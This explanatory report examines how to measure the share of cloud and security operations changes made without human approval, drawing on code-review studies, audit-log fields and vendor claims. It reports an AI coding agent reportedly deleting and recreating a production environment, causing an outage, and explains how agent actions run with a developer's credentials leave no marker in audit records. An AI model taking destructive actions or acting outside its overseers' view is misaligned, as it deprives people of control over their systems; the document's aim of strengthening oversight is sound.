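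A person can approve the change by reviewing it, by merging it manually, or by confirming the deployment if the pipeline pauses for confirmation. A team can also choose to require none of these steps.

Software can write a change, approve it or deploy it, and the share of changes counted as automated depends on which step is measured. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes in a month. People write 600, programs that update software components write 300, and AI agents write 100. Colleagues review 500 of the changes that people wrote, and the people who wrote the other 100 merge them themselves. People approve all of the agents' changes and 50 of the component updates. A rule merges the other 250 updates once they pass their tests. The pipeline deploys 950 of the 1,000 changes without pausing, including those 250, and an engineer confirms the remaining 50.

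| What the company counts | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that software wrote | 400 | 40% |
| Changes merged without a second person's review | 350 | 35% |
| Changes that a rule merged, with no person approving | 250 | 25% |
| Changes deployed without a person confirming the deployment | 950 | 95% |

The autonomy share is 25%. The 95% figure includes hundreds of changes that a colleague had approved before the pipeline deployed them. The 35% figure includes 100 changes that their authors merged without review. Those aren't autonomous, because a person decided on each one. The 40% figure measures who wrote the changes, as do AI companies' figures for how much of their code AI writes.

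### Standard changes

Many companies also run changes through IT service management, a set of procedures for operating computer systems as a service. These procedures normally require someone to assess and authorize each change. The exception is the standard change, which is routine and low-risk. The company approves this type of change once, along with instructions for carrying it out, and after that nobody needs to ask permission each time. Renewing a website's security certificate is a common example.

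A standard change is therefore a standing approval. If a script renews 500 certificates under one standard change, all 500 renewals are autonomous, even though the company's records may list each one as approved. None would be autonomous if a technician renewed them by hand, because she would decide on each renewal. If a firm reports that 80% of its changes are standard, that figure measures how much it approves in advance, and the share of its changes that are autonomous could be almost any size.

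### Automation before AI agents

Cloud operations were highly automated before AI agents. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, a 2016 article, reports that on a typical workday Google's developers committed 16,000 changes to the company's shared code and automated systems committed another 24,000, or 60% of the total. People made most of the commits until 2012, after which automation accounted for most of the growth in commits.

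Google expected someone to review all code before it entered the repository, so the 60% is not an autonomy share. One of its tools, Rosie, took a large edit that a developer had prepared, such as replacing an outdated function everywhere, and split it into many small patches. It tested each patch, sent it to the people responsible for that part of the code, and committed it once it passed both the tests and the review. The count of 24,000 doesn't separate such patches from commits that nobody reviewed, so the autonomy share could have been anywhere from about zero to 60%.

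Meta's figures are about deployment. In *Conveyor*, Grubic, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the tool that deploys nearly all of the company's software. They studied more than 30,000 pipelines over three weeks in April and May 2023 and counted a pipeline as fully automated if it needed no human confirmation.

| Kind of pipeline | Share of all pipelines | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Regular services | 24.4% | 96.5% |
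| Largest services (also counted among the regular ones) | 0.45% | 71.8% |
| Machine learning models | 44.4% | 99.9% |
| Other pipelines that deploy something | 6.7% | 94.1% |

In early 2018, 12% of Meta's services had fully automated deployment, so most of the rise in automated deployment happened before coding agents existed. Meta relied on tests and health checks instead of manual approval. Its deployment tool updates some machines, compares measures such as error rates with those from before the update, and by default reverses the release if a check fails. The reversal is also an autonomous action. Developers manually reversed or patched 0.92% of finished deployments.

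The 96.5% is a share of pipelines, so a service on 10,000 servers counts the same as one on ten. The largest services use 80% of Meta's computing capacity, and more than a quarter of their pipelines wait for a person to confirm a deployment. If the services that wait are about as big as those that don't, fully automated pipelines cover roughly 77% of capacity. Grubic and colleagues explain that some of these large services have such complex health checks that no setting catches most bad releases without raising many false alarms. Counting deployments instead of pipelines would probably raise the automated share above 96.5%, since a pipeline that deploys every code change runs more often than one that waits for confirmation. Even the pipelines that wait may first deploy to a few machines automatically.

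It is also hard to decide what counts as one deployment. Meta's largest service runs on more than half a million machines, receives thousands of code changes each workday and gets a new version every three hours. A day's work on it could count as thousands of changes, eight releases or about four million machine updates. None of the Conveyor figures covers what happened before the code entered the repository, when a colleague may have reviewed it.

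Google's automatic scaling involves no code change. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sets how much processing power and memory each program may use and how many copies of it run. The software calculates new limits from each program's past use and passes them to the system that runs Google's machines, which applies them. Programs it controlled accounted for over 48% of the resources used across Google's machines. In CloudBolt's 2026 survey, by contrast, only 27% of respondents said their organizations typically applied such changes automatically.

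The share of *adjustments* that ran without individual approval was probably well above 48%, because software can adjust limits far more often than people do. If software reset the limits of half the programs daily and people reset the other half monthly, software would make 30 of every 31 adjustments, or 97%. At the time, a program's owner had to opt in and could set upper and lower bounds, so the adjustments ran under standing approval. Autopilot also used machine learning, so a learned model was changing production systems at one of the world's largest companies years before anyone sold AI agents to do this.

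### Who writes infrastructure changes now

The largest recent count comes from GitHub, a website where developers store code and review each other's changes. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure files between January 2025 and May 2026. They sorted the pull requests' authors in three steps.

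1. If an AI agent's account opened the pull request, or its description carried an agent's signature, they labeled the author a disclosed agent.
2. They searched every commit in the remaining pull requests for traces such as "Generated with Claude Code" or an agent's email address. One match was enough to label the author a silent agent, even though a developer had usually opened the pull request under her own name.
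3. If GitHub listed the account behind a remaining pull request as a bot, they labeled the author an automation bot. They labeled everyone else human.

The last two columns of the table apply their merge rates to their counts.

| Author | Pull requests | Share | Merge rate | Merged (approx.) | Share of merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 57.1% | 78.9% | 157,300 | 64% |
| Automation bot | 111,192 | 31.8% | 51.8% | 57,600 | 23% |
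| Silent agent | 27,842 | 8.0% | 87.4% | 24,300 | 10% |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 3.1% | 76.3% | 8,200 | 3% |

Software therefore wrote about 43% of the proposed changes and 36% of those that were merged. AI agents' share is growing quickly. Before May 2025, they opened fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month. In May 2026, they opened 8,057, about 23% of that month's total.

The labels can be wrong in both directions. If a developer pastes in an agent's work without leaving a trace, the work counts as human, while a pull request with nine commits by a person and one by an agent counts as the agent's. The bot share also depends on the denominator. Barrak and colleagues give it as both 32.9% and 35.8% of "ostensibly human" pull requests, using the same count of bots, because the 35.8% leaves the silent agents out of the total.

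Merge rates offer a hint about whether people review changes, but software can also reject them. In the same repositories, silent agents' changes were merged 4.0 percentage points less often than people's, and disclosed agents' changes 10.4 points less often. Maintainers explicitly rejected only about 6% of the disclosed agents' refused changes and 3% of the silent agents', and most of the refusals had no stated reason. Of the ten refused upgrades by silent agents that the researchers read, automation had closed four as stale.

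Barrak and colleagues also suggest which kinds of change teams might delegate to agents, which is similar to deciding what should be a standard change. Modifying existing settings looks suitable because silent agents' changes of this kind were accepted about as often as people's and showed few signs of risk. Adding resources to an existing setup needs more care, since 24.1% of agents' changes of that kind broadened someone's access permissions. The researchers chose the criteria after seeing the results and call them exploratory, so a company should test them on its own changes before using them.

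### Agent-written changes and human review

Several studies of code review use AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. They mostly use a subset of 33,596 from repositories that at least 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents by their accounts, labels added by their platforms, and information attached to commits. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the subset, so any overall figure mostly reflects Codex's pull requests.

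In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of these pull requests, review by AI alone for 22.7%, and visible human participation for 15.9%. To separate people from bots, they looked for accounts with names containing "[bot]" or "ci" and checked the matches by hand. As a result, they removed 1,044 pull requests from the dataset's sample of supposedly human work.

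These percentages include proposals that were never merged. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, provides the missing number, since his figures for almost the same subset add up to 24,014 merged pull requests. Duma and colleagues found human participation in 5,350 pull requests altogether. Even if every one of those was merged, at least 18,664 were merged without it:

$$\frac{24{,}014 - 5{,}350}{24{,}014} \approx 78\%$$

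So at least 78% of the merged changes had no visible human review. Another study of AIDev, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), suggests a much lower share. It covers 11,048 closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, of which 6,774 were merged. Only 1,249 of the closed pull requests had no human comments, so at most about 18% of the merged ones lacked a human comment.

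Reviewers in more popular repositories may well be more careful, but that can't fully explain the gap. The study counts 9,799 pull requests as human-reviewed, while Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in only 5,350 across a larger set that should include nearly all the same repositories. The two studies must define human involvement differently. Perhaps one counts ordinary discussion that the other leaves out, or treats a pull request with no comments as human-reviewed. Until someone reconciles the two counts, neither the 78% nor the 18% is safe to quote alone.

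Neither figure measures the share of changes made without human approval. A developer who reads a pull request and merges it without commenting has approved it, but Duma and colleagues class it as unreviewed because the records they used don't show silent approvals. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) adds that AIDev does not distinguish agents working autonomously from agents making a change that a person requested. The subset's pull requests came from 1,797 developers, about 19 each, and many of those developers were probably merging work they had just requested.

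A human comment on a change also does not always mean that a person approved it. Of the human comments on agents' pull requests, 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error. Duma and colleagues count comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

Their comparison of pull requests by agents and humans is the best reason not to blame AI for the missing reviews. In repositories that had both, people visibly took part in 30.1% of those by agents and 30.8% of those by humans. Open-source projects apparently merged a lot of code without much recorded discussion, whoever wrote it. But an agent's unreviewed change may have had no human attention at all, while a human's has had at least its author's.

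AI reviewers make this more likely. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review had overtaken human review in repositories that adopted coding agents. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) uses the term "closed-loop AI review" for cases where AI both writes and reviews a change, but notes that a person may also have reviewed the change without appearing in the data. Even if only AI reviewed a change, a person may still have merged it.

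The most important files for cloud operations are the CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) files, which control testing and deployment. An edit to one of them can affect every later change by removing a test or the pause at which a deployment waits for a person. Ghaleb found that 2,383 of the agents' pull requests, about 7%, changed these files. Of those, 67.8% were merged, compared with 71.8% of the others. He suggests that reviewers may have scrutinized them slightly more, though the gap is small and varies between agents. Copilot's and Devin's changes to these files were merged more often than their other changes.

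We can't assume the 78% applies to deployment files. Agents had 1,615 changes to these files merged, and all or none of them could be among the 5,350 pull requests in which Duma and colleagues saw a person take part. The published totals therefore allow any share from 0% to 100%. Barrak and colleagues' figures don't give the share for infrastructure files either, because they cover authorship and merging but not who approved the changes.

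### Dependency updates

Most modern software depends on components that other people maintain. Bots such as Dependabot and Renovate look for new versions and open a pull request for each one. A team can review these requests by hand or set a rule that merges them when the tests pass. An update merged by such a rule is a clear example of an autonomous change, and the decision usually involves no AI model.

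Upgrades made up about 88% of the bots' infrastructure pull requests in Barrak and colleagues' study. The median bot pull request changed 26 lines in one file, while the median human one changed 71 lines in four files. The bots' merge rate was low, at 51.8%, mostly because a newer version had superseded about 70% of the refused updates before anyone merged them. If a bot proposes versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 of a component and the team merges only the last, the merge rate is 33% even though the component is up to date.

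Bots wrote about 23% of the merged infrastructure changes, so automatic merging of their changes adds between 0 and about 23 percentage points to the autonomy share, depending on how many were merged by rules rather than by people. Component updates that fix security flaws can account for very little of this. Barrak and colleagues estimate, after correcting for labeling errors, that only about 0.5% of bots' pull requests were meant to reduce a security risk. That may be too low, since a routine-looking upgrade can contain a security fix that its description doesn't mention.

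The choice between reviewing an update and merging it automatically matters most for security updates. Waiting for a reviewer leaves a known hole open for longer, while merging at once means trusting whoever published the new version. A team might reasonably merge urgent fixes automatically and review everything else. The share of its updates merged without human approval would then depend partly on how many flaws other people found that month.

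### Changes that the logs miss

A change merged in a public repository doesn't always reach a production cloud. Some repositories hold coursework, demonstrations or templates that nobody runs, so merging a change there alters only a file. In their later analyses, Barrak and colleagues excluded projects that only test or demonstrate a tool, but the authorship counts above include those projects. A private company may also require approvals that a volunteer project doesn't, or deploy from a repository that outsiders can't see.

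The researchers' search method could also inflate software's share. They searched for pull requests whose titles and descriptions mention a tool such as Terraform. This would miss an engineer's pull request that says only "add two servers". A bot's title is likely to name the component it upgrades, and agents tend to write long descriptions, which are more likely to mention a tool. The effect could be small, but nobody can estimate it from the collected pull requests alone.

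Even a complete log of a company's own changes would not distinguish careful approvals from careless ones like those in Anthropic's experiment. A partial check is to compare the time between each request and its approval with the length of the change, since someone who approved 300 lines in four seconds probably didn't read them.

The larger gap is changes that never pass through a file. During an outage, an engineer may double the size of a database through the cloud provider's web console. No pull request records this. If a colleague later updates the files to match, the log shows a small correction with the colleague as its author and the wrong date. Automatic scaling also bypasses the log, since software such as Autopilot adjusts running systems directly.

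Leaving console changes, which people mostly make by hand, out of a change log raises the apparent share of autonomous changes, while leaving out automatic scaling lowers it. Suppose a company's log has 100 changes, 25 of them autonomous. If engineers also made 50 changes in the console, the true share is 25 of 150, or 17%. If automatic scaling made 850 adjustments on top of those, the true share is 875 of 1,000, or 88%. Finding these missing changes requires the cloud provider's audit records, which list operations carried out in the cloud itself.

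## What audit records can and cannot show about approval

Audit records include many changes that never reach a change log, and they are good evidence of which account made a change and when. They are much weaker evidence of whether a person approved it, because people usually give approval elsewhere, such as in a chat channel or a code review, before the request reaches the cloud.

### What a cloud audit record contains

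Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps its audit records in its CloudTrail service. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists the basic fields, including the operation, the region, the service that received the request and the identity that made it.

AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* breaks the identity down further. The simplest case is a named user, such as Alice. A person or program can also take on a role, which is a set of permissions that comes with temporary credentials. The record then gives the role and a session name, which may not reveal who used it. An administrator can require people to identify themselves when they take on a role, and CloudTrail then includes that identity in the records of what they do. Without this setup, the records don't include that identity.

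Other fields record delegation. When a request comes from an AWS service, such as the one that adds and removes servers automatically, the `invokedBy` field names that service. A newer field gives the account number of an outside company that makes a request using temporary access the customer has delegated. A third field identifies the user on whose behalf a request was made, if that user signed in through AWS's central sign-in service.

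According to *AuditLog*, Google Cloud's audit records can include the email address of the person or service account (an account that a program uses) that made the request, and the chain of identities that acted through a service account. If one Google service acted for a user through another, the record can also include the original user. Microsoft Azure's Activity Log similarly records the operation, the time and the caller.

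Neither AWS's identity fields nor Google Cloud's record format includes a general field for the person who approved an operation, though several fields could easily be mistaken for one. The last row of the table comes from the AWS guide that explains how CloudTrail logs the use of AWS's server for AI agents.

| Field or entry | What it records | Why it does not show approval of the action |
|---|---|---|
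| AWS: `mfaAuthenticated` | Whether the user signed in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device | An agent can go on using the session after the person has signed in |
| Google Cloud: `granted` | Whether the account had permission for the operation | Software checks this automatically |
| Google Cloud: access-grant ID | Which grant of elevated access allowed the operation | A colleague may have approved the access without seeing what the account would do with it |
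| AWS: `AuthorizeOAuth2Access` | That a user allowed an agent's software to connect | The user authorized the connection, not each later action |

An investigator can still use the access-grant ID to look up the grant and see who approved it. The approval is a standing one, because it covers everything the account does under the grant.

### Markers for AI agents

Some newer fields identify AI agents. They mostly concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, such as one that lists or deletes stored files.

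In late 2025, AWS launched a preview of four MCP servers that it runs itself. It later introduced two markers that these servers attach to every request they pass on. One shows that the request came through an AWS-run server, and the other identifies the server. Customers can use these markers in permission rules, for instance to let agents read stored files but not delete them.

A post on the AWS security blog gives a sample audit record of an agent reading a file. The identity is a developer's role, and the `invokedBy` field contains the name of the MCP server. Without that name, the record would look as if the developer had read the file herself.

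Agents can also change things without leaving a marker. If a coding agent such as Claude Code or Amazon's Kiro runs AWS's command-line tool through a shell command, the request goes straight to AWS with the developer's credentials and no marker. Customers can run their own MCP servers, which add no marker unless the customer writes code to tag each session. The tag appears in the record of the session's start, so an investigator has to match session names to find the operations that followed.

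A marker also doesn't show that an action was autonomous. If a developer reads an agent's request to delete a file and clicks "yes", the record has the same marker as a deletion that nobody saw. AWS presents the markers as a way to separate AI-driven actions from human-initiated ones, but a human may have approved an AI-driven action.

Counting markers can therefore include changes that a person approved and miss changes that no one approved. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, 40 through an AWS-run server and 60 by shell command, and only the first group is marked. The developer approves 30 of the first group and none of the second. The count of marked changes is 40, but 70 changes were made without approval, and only 10 of those 70 are marked.

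Google Cloud's record format has a block of information for calls made by agents. Since the block describes the caller, it probably has the same limitation.

Giving each agent its own account is more reliable. AWS recommends separate roles for agents, with a tag that identifies them. An agent on a company's server normally runs under a role the company chose, so its operations are fairly easy to find. On a developer's computer, the developer chooses the credentials, and the agent's shell commands may use her own credentials even if she set up a separate role for its MCP server.

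In July 2025, AWS changed the records from its central sign-in service so that customers could more easily link events to a specific user. The change helps customers identify whose session an event came from, but not whether the user or an agent working in that session took the action.

### A console that records approvals

Security consoles can be more informative, because analysts often approve actions in the same system that carries them out. Microsoft's *The Action center* describes one such console in Microsoft Defender, a family of security products. The console tracks containment actions, such as isolating a device, that are awaiting approval or have already been taken.

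The Action center in Microsoft Defender has a Pending tab, where analysts can approve or reject actions singly or in groups of the same type, and a History tab, which is an audit log. According to Microsoft, the History tab mixes actions that followed automated investigations, actions the security team approved, commands staff ran during live sessions, and actions by the antivirus software. Anyone calculating the share of containment actions taken without human approval would have to separate these groups first.

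The word "approved" in an audit record does not reliably show that a person approved the action. In a practitioner's blog post on automatic removal of malicious email, Appel notes that automated actions appear in the History tab with the decision "Approved". Anyone who treated every approved action in that log as a human decision would wrongly count those automatic removals.

An older SecurityWeek report on Defender's automation settings also describes software as approving its own remediation actions, which happens at the "Full" level. At the "Semi" level, a person has to approve them. Microsoft changed the default to "Full", citing better accuracy in detecting malware. The same action could therefore be autonomous on one laptop and not on another, so an investigator needs to know which setting applied to the device at the time.

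### From records to an estimate

A company with access to its own records could estimate its autonomy share in five steps.

1. Choose a class of action and a period, and keep only the operations that changed something. CloudTrail records have a read-only flag, which helps remove lookups. Drop requests that failed or that the cloud refused, and merge entries that belong to the same operation.
2. Identify the actor. Follow the role session, the delegation fields and any agent marker back to a person, a fixed rule or an AI agent.
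3. Search the ticketing system, chat, code reviews and the security console for a person's prior approval of that particular action.
4. Label each action "human-approved", "autonomous" or "unresolved". Actions that people carried out themselves count as human-approved.
5. Report the unresolved actions separately, and give the autonomy share as a range.

If $N$ is the number of actions, $A$ the number labeled autonomous and $U$ the number unresolved, then

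$$\frac{A}{N} \le \text{autonomy share} \le \frac{A+U}{N}$$

provided that the other labels are correct. The lower end assumes that a person approved every unresolved action, and the upper end assumes that nobody approved any of them.

A missing approval record is often weak evidence that nobody approved an action. If a company's pipeline can't run without a ticket number, an operation that bypassed the pipeline and has no ticket probably had no approval. But if engineers also approve changes by phone, a missing ticket is very weak evidence. An action should therefore be labeled autonomous only if there is positive evidence that it was, such as a setting that lets the agent act without asking for approval.

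Matching actions to approvals works best when their records share an identifier, such as a ticket number or an edit ID. Without one, an investigator has to rely on the time, the system affected and the type of action, which is error-prone. Suppose an analyst writes "yes, isolate it" in chat at 14:02, and a playbook isolates two laptops at 14:03. If she meant only one of them, matching by time alone would wrongly count both as approved.

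A narrow time window can also miss real approvals. SecurityWeek reports that Defender can queue an action for an offline device and run it when the device reconnects. An analyst might approve an isolation on Friday that takes effect on Monday, and a one-hour window would miss that approval.

### Five entries, worked through

Here are five invented entries from one company's cloud and security records.

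| Entry | Account in the record | What the other records contain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An autoscaler adds a server | The cloud's scaling service | A scaling rule, with no step for approval | Autonomous |
| 2. A pipeline changes a database setting | The pipeline's service account | A colleague's review of that exact edit, before deployment | Human-approved |
| 3. An agent opens a network port during an engineer's session | The engineer | Nothing about whether she approved it | Unresolved |
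| 4. A playbook isolates a computer | The playbook's service account | An analyst's "yes" in chat, naming the computer | Human-approved |
| 5. An agent replaces an access key | The agent's own account | A setting that lets the agent replace keys without asking | Autonomous |

The quick method is to treat every non-human account as autonomous. Four of the five entries have one, which gives 80%.

The quick method gets the second and fourth entries wrong. For the second, the investigator starts with the pipeline's role session. AWS explains that CloudTrail can link such a session to the outside identity that started it, here the company's code-hosting service. That service's records show the pipeline run, the edit it deployed, and who reviewed the edit. For the fourth, the investigator uses the computer's name and the time to find the chat message.

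With those two approvals included, the first and fifth entries are definitely autonomous, so the share is at least 40%. It stays at 40% if the engineer read and approved the agent's request in the third entry, but rises to 60% if the agent opened the port without asking. The quick method counted this entry as human because the account was hers, so it may also have made the opposite mistake of counting an autonomous action as human.

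Leaving out the third entry and reporting two of four, or 50%, is reasonable only if unresolved actions are as likely to be autonomous as the others. They are probably more likely to be autonomous, since many are unresolved because an agent was using a person's credentials.

The share of actions that AI agents took autonomously is different again. If the autoscaler follows a fixed rule, that share is one in five, or two in five if the engineer didn't approve the third action.

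### Where the method fails

Borrowed credentials are probably the hardest problem, because they hide who acted. AWS warns that developers often give agents their own administrator credentials, or a role that a whole team shares. If five engineers and two agents use one role, the cloud's records may not show which of them took an action. Thousands of requests in seconds may point to an agent, but an ordinary script that an engineer wrote and started can work as fast. The agent's own history is better evidence, if the company keeps it.

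Someone may approve an action through a channel that nobody searches. During an outage, a manager might approve a restart on a video call. A customer might tell its security provider by phone to isolate a server. The restart and the isolation would both look autonomous to someone who searched only the ticketing system.

Records also expire at different times. KodeKloud's *Demo CloudTrail*, a set of training notes, explains that CloudTrail's console shows the last 90 days by default, and that keeping records longer requires extra setup. Suppose a company carries out 10 containment actions a day and analysts approve 7 of them in chat, so the true autonomy share is 30%. If the company keeps its security records for 90 days but its chat for only 30, an investigator will find 900 actions and 210 approvals. Treating the other 690 as autonomous gives 77%. The investigator could avoid this error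 by using only the last 30 days.

Some logging is off until a customer turns it on. CloudTrail classifies calls that agents make through AWS-run MCP servers as data events, which AWS says customers must enable separately. Suppose that in one month agents make 300 changes through such a server without approval and engineers make 700 by hand. If the company hasn't enabled data events, its records will contain only the engineers' 700 changes, so the autonomy share will appear to be 0% instead of 30%.

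One decision can also produce multiple entries. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs*, a long-running operation writes one entry when it starts and another when it finishes. The two share an identifier, so they are easy to merge. An agent's request through an AWS-run MCP server can produce one entry for the tool call and another for the operation that follows.

Actions are harder to count when one approval leads to many separate changes. Suppose an engineer approves a deployment that updates 200 servers, and an autoscaler adds 50 servers, one at a time. Counting each server gives an autonomy share of 50 out of 250, or 20%. Counting each decision gives 50 out of 51, or 98%. Both counts are correct, so a careful report would include both.

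Finally, a customer can't see everything its vendors do. When an MDR provider closes a case on its own platform, the customer's cloud account has no record of it. AWS's field for delegated access helps when a vendor makes changes inside the customer's account, but it gives only the vendor's account number. The customer would need the vendor's own records to find out whether an analyst or a program made the decision.

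### The Kiro dispute

In December 2025, a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The argument that followed shows how hard it can be to establish what a person approved, even when nobody disputes that an AI tool was involved.

The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes that report, in which four people familiar with the matter said engineers had used Kiro to make certain changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage.

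Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon also said, in comments quoted by Engadget, that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". The employee involved had "broader permissions than expected", which Amazon called an access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

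Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's account could both be true, because they address different questions. An approval prompt determines whether the agent sends a request, and the role's permissions determine what can happen once that request reaches the cloud. A misconfigured role can explain why a deletion succeeded, but it doesn't show who decided on it. The default setting doesn't show who decided either, because the engineer may have changed it.

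If Kiro did delete the environment, at least three versions of events are compatible with a misconfigured role.

| What the engineer may have done | Was the deletion autonomous? |
|---|---|
| Approved a prompt for the deletion itself | No |
| Approved a general plan to fix the problem, after which Kiro chose to delete the environment | Yes |
| Turned off the prompts beforehand | Yes, under standing approval |

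Some evidence supports the second or third version. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who told the Financial Times, "The engineers let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention." But the employee was anonymous and was talking about two outages together. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. "Without intervention" could also mean that the engineers approved each step without questioning it.

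A third description, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) in the OECD's incident database, says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". The database labels this text as AI-generated and cautions against treating it as the OECD's official view. If the role allowed the deletion, the change was authorized in the technical sense, although Amazon evidently had not meant the employee to have that much access.

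CloudTrail records could settle part of the dispute by showing which role made the changes, which operations it carried out and when. But if Kiro worked through shell commands, the records might contain only the engineer's role, with no sign of an agent. Any approval prompt and the engineer's answer would be in Kiro's own history. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. For anyone outside Amazon, the action belongs in the unresolved group.

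Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which should leave an approval record for investigators. However, a colleague who approves an engineer's access has not necessarily approved what the engineer, or an agent using her session, does with it.

Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed a separate incident at its online store to an engineer following inaccurate advice, which an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer made the change herself, an audit record would name her as the actor, and the action would correctly count as human-approved, even though the mistake began with the agent.

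## Why firms' figures differ and how marketing inflates them

Two companies can report very different shares of actions taken without human approval even if both keep complete records, count the same way and give their software the same freedom. A gap between two published figures therefore does not by itself mean that either company exaggerated.

### The mix of work

Suppose two firms have identical rules. Without approval, software at both firms carries out 90% of low-impact actions, such as quarantining an email, and 5% of high-impact ones, such as isolating a server. Low-impact work makes up 90% of all actions at the first firm and 40% at the second.

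$$\text{first firm: } 0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.815$$

$$\text{second firm: } 0.4 \times 0.90 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.39$$

The first firm reports 81.5% and the second 39%. The first looks twice as autonomous, perhaps only because it receives more junk email.

Applying both firms' rates to the same mix of work removes this effect. Statisticians do this when they compare death rates in a country with a young population and one with an old population. If half of the work is low-impact, the share of actions taken without human approval is $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.05$, or 47.5%, at both firms.

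The 47.5% figure doesn't describe either firm's real workload. When two firms have different rules, the choice of mix can determine which one looks more autonomous.

| | Low-impact actions | High-impact actions | Share if 90% of work is low-impact | Share if 40% is low-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third firm | 95% | 2% | 85.7% | 39.2% |
| Fourth firm | 80% | 30% | 75% | 50% |

Someone who mainly worries about servers going offline should ignore the totals and compare the 2% with the 30%.

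Reweighting works only if firms publish a share for each class of action. Sophos and Stellar Cyber have each published a share for closures but none for containment, so outsiders can't reweight their figures to a common mix of actions.

The mix also changes over time within a firm, so the first firm's share would fall in a month with a serious ransomware attack even if nobody changed a setting.

### Other honest differences

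Products also group alerts differently, so the same work can produce different figures. Suppose a routine network scan sets off 900 harmless alerts, and 20 real attacks set off five each. Software closes all the alerts from the scan, and analysts handle the attacks. A product that counts each alert separately reports that software closed 900 of 1,000, or 90%. A product that groups related alerts might count the scan as 5 cases and the attacks as 20, and report that software closed 5 of 25, or 20%.

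Default settings affect the share of actions taken without approval because some customers never change them. When Microsoft made full automation the default in Defender, and when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, the share presumably rose at firms that accepted the default. Other customers choose their settings carefully. A hospital might require approval for every isolation because the computer could be running medical equipment, while a design agency might let the same product isolate any laptop automatically.

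Outsourcing makes figures especially hard to compare, and 85% of respondents in Darktrace's survey preferred to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. Suppose a customer's systems raise 1,000 alerts. The provider's software closes 700, the provider's analysts handle 250, and the customer's own staff handle the last 50. The provider can report an autonomy share of 70%. The customer's internal records contain only the 50 alerts its staff handled, which gives 0%. The customer could also truthfully say that 95% of alerts never reached its staff, but that figure includes the 250 handled by the provider's analysts.

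The reporting period matters too, since firms often give software more freedom over time. If software closes 20% of alerts from January to June and 80% from July to December, and the number of alerts stays the same, the share is 50% for the year and 80% for the last quarter. An annual report would probably use the 50% figure, and a sales presentation the 80% figure.

### How marketing raises a figure

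A vendor usually has several accurate figures to choose from, and an obvious reason to publish the highest.

A firm can choose a favorable denominator. Stellar Cyber's 64% was most likely a share of the verdicts its tool reached, which covered about one in eleven of the 138,475 alerts in its announcement. In the same announcement, Stellar Cyber quotes the chief executive of M-Theory Group, a service provider, who praises the tool for closing "64% of false positives", which is a different claim. This could be carelessness, but it makes the product look better.

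A vendor can also count closing harmless alerts as response. Stellar Cyber's announcement quotes Christopher Steffen of the research firm EMA, who says the study proves that the approach can move teams toward "mean time to neutralize", a measure of how fast they stop attacks. But all the alerts closed in the trials were ones the tool had classified as harmless, so closing them stopped no attacks, though it may have given analysts more time for real ones. The difference between closing alerts and stopping attacks matters most where attacks are rare. If 990 of 1,000 alerts are harmless and software closes exactly those, a vendor could advertise "99% automated response" even though every attack waits for a person.

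Quoting the best customer's results has a similar effect. Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants, told investors in January 2023 that its product had consistently completed more than 95% of orders without intervention. In December it disclosed that the average across restaurants using its own technology was 85%, and that only certain restaurants had reached 95%, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). The average could have changed in those eleven months, but a customer who expected 95% would still probably have got less. Trial results need similar caution, because customers who agree to a trial may be unusually keen, and the vendor has a strong incentive to give them extra help.

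Vendors can present planned capabilities as if customers already use them. According to Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a vendor announced nine categories of security agent in April 2025, but the vendor's trial documentation from August 2026 lists only one agent, for triage and investigation, with capped usage. Vectra sells competing products, and paying customers may get more than trial users, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

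Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, and Oliver Rochford, co-founder of Aunoo AI, made a broader comparison using more than 30 vendor briefings, interviews with people who run AI tools in live SOCs, and discussions on Reddit and Discord. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached* reports that vendors promised autonomous investigation and a path to operations without people, while practitioners described something different. Google sells one of these products too, and people who post on Reddit may be the least satisfied users. The comparison supports the view that vendors' claims exceed actual use, but it doesn't measure the gap in percentage points.

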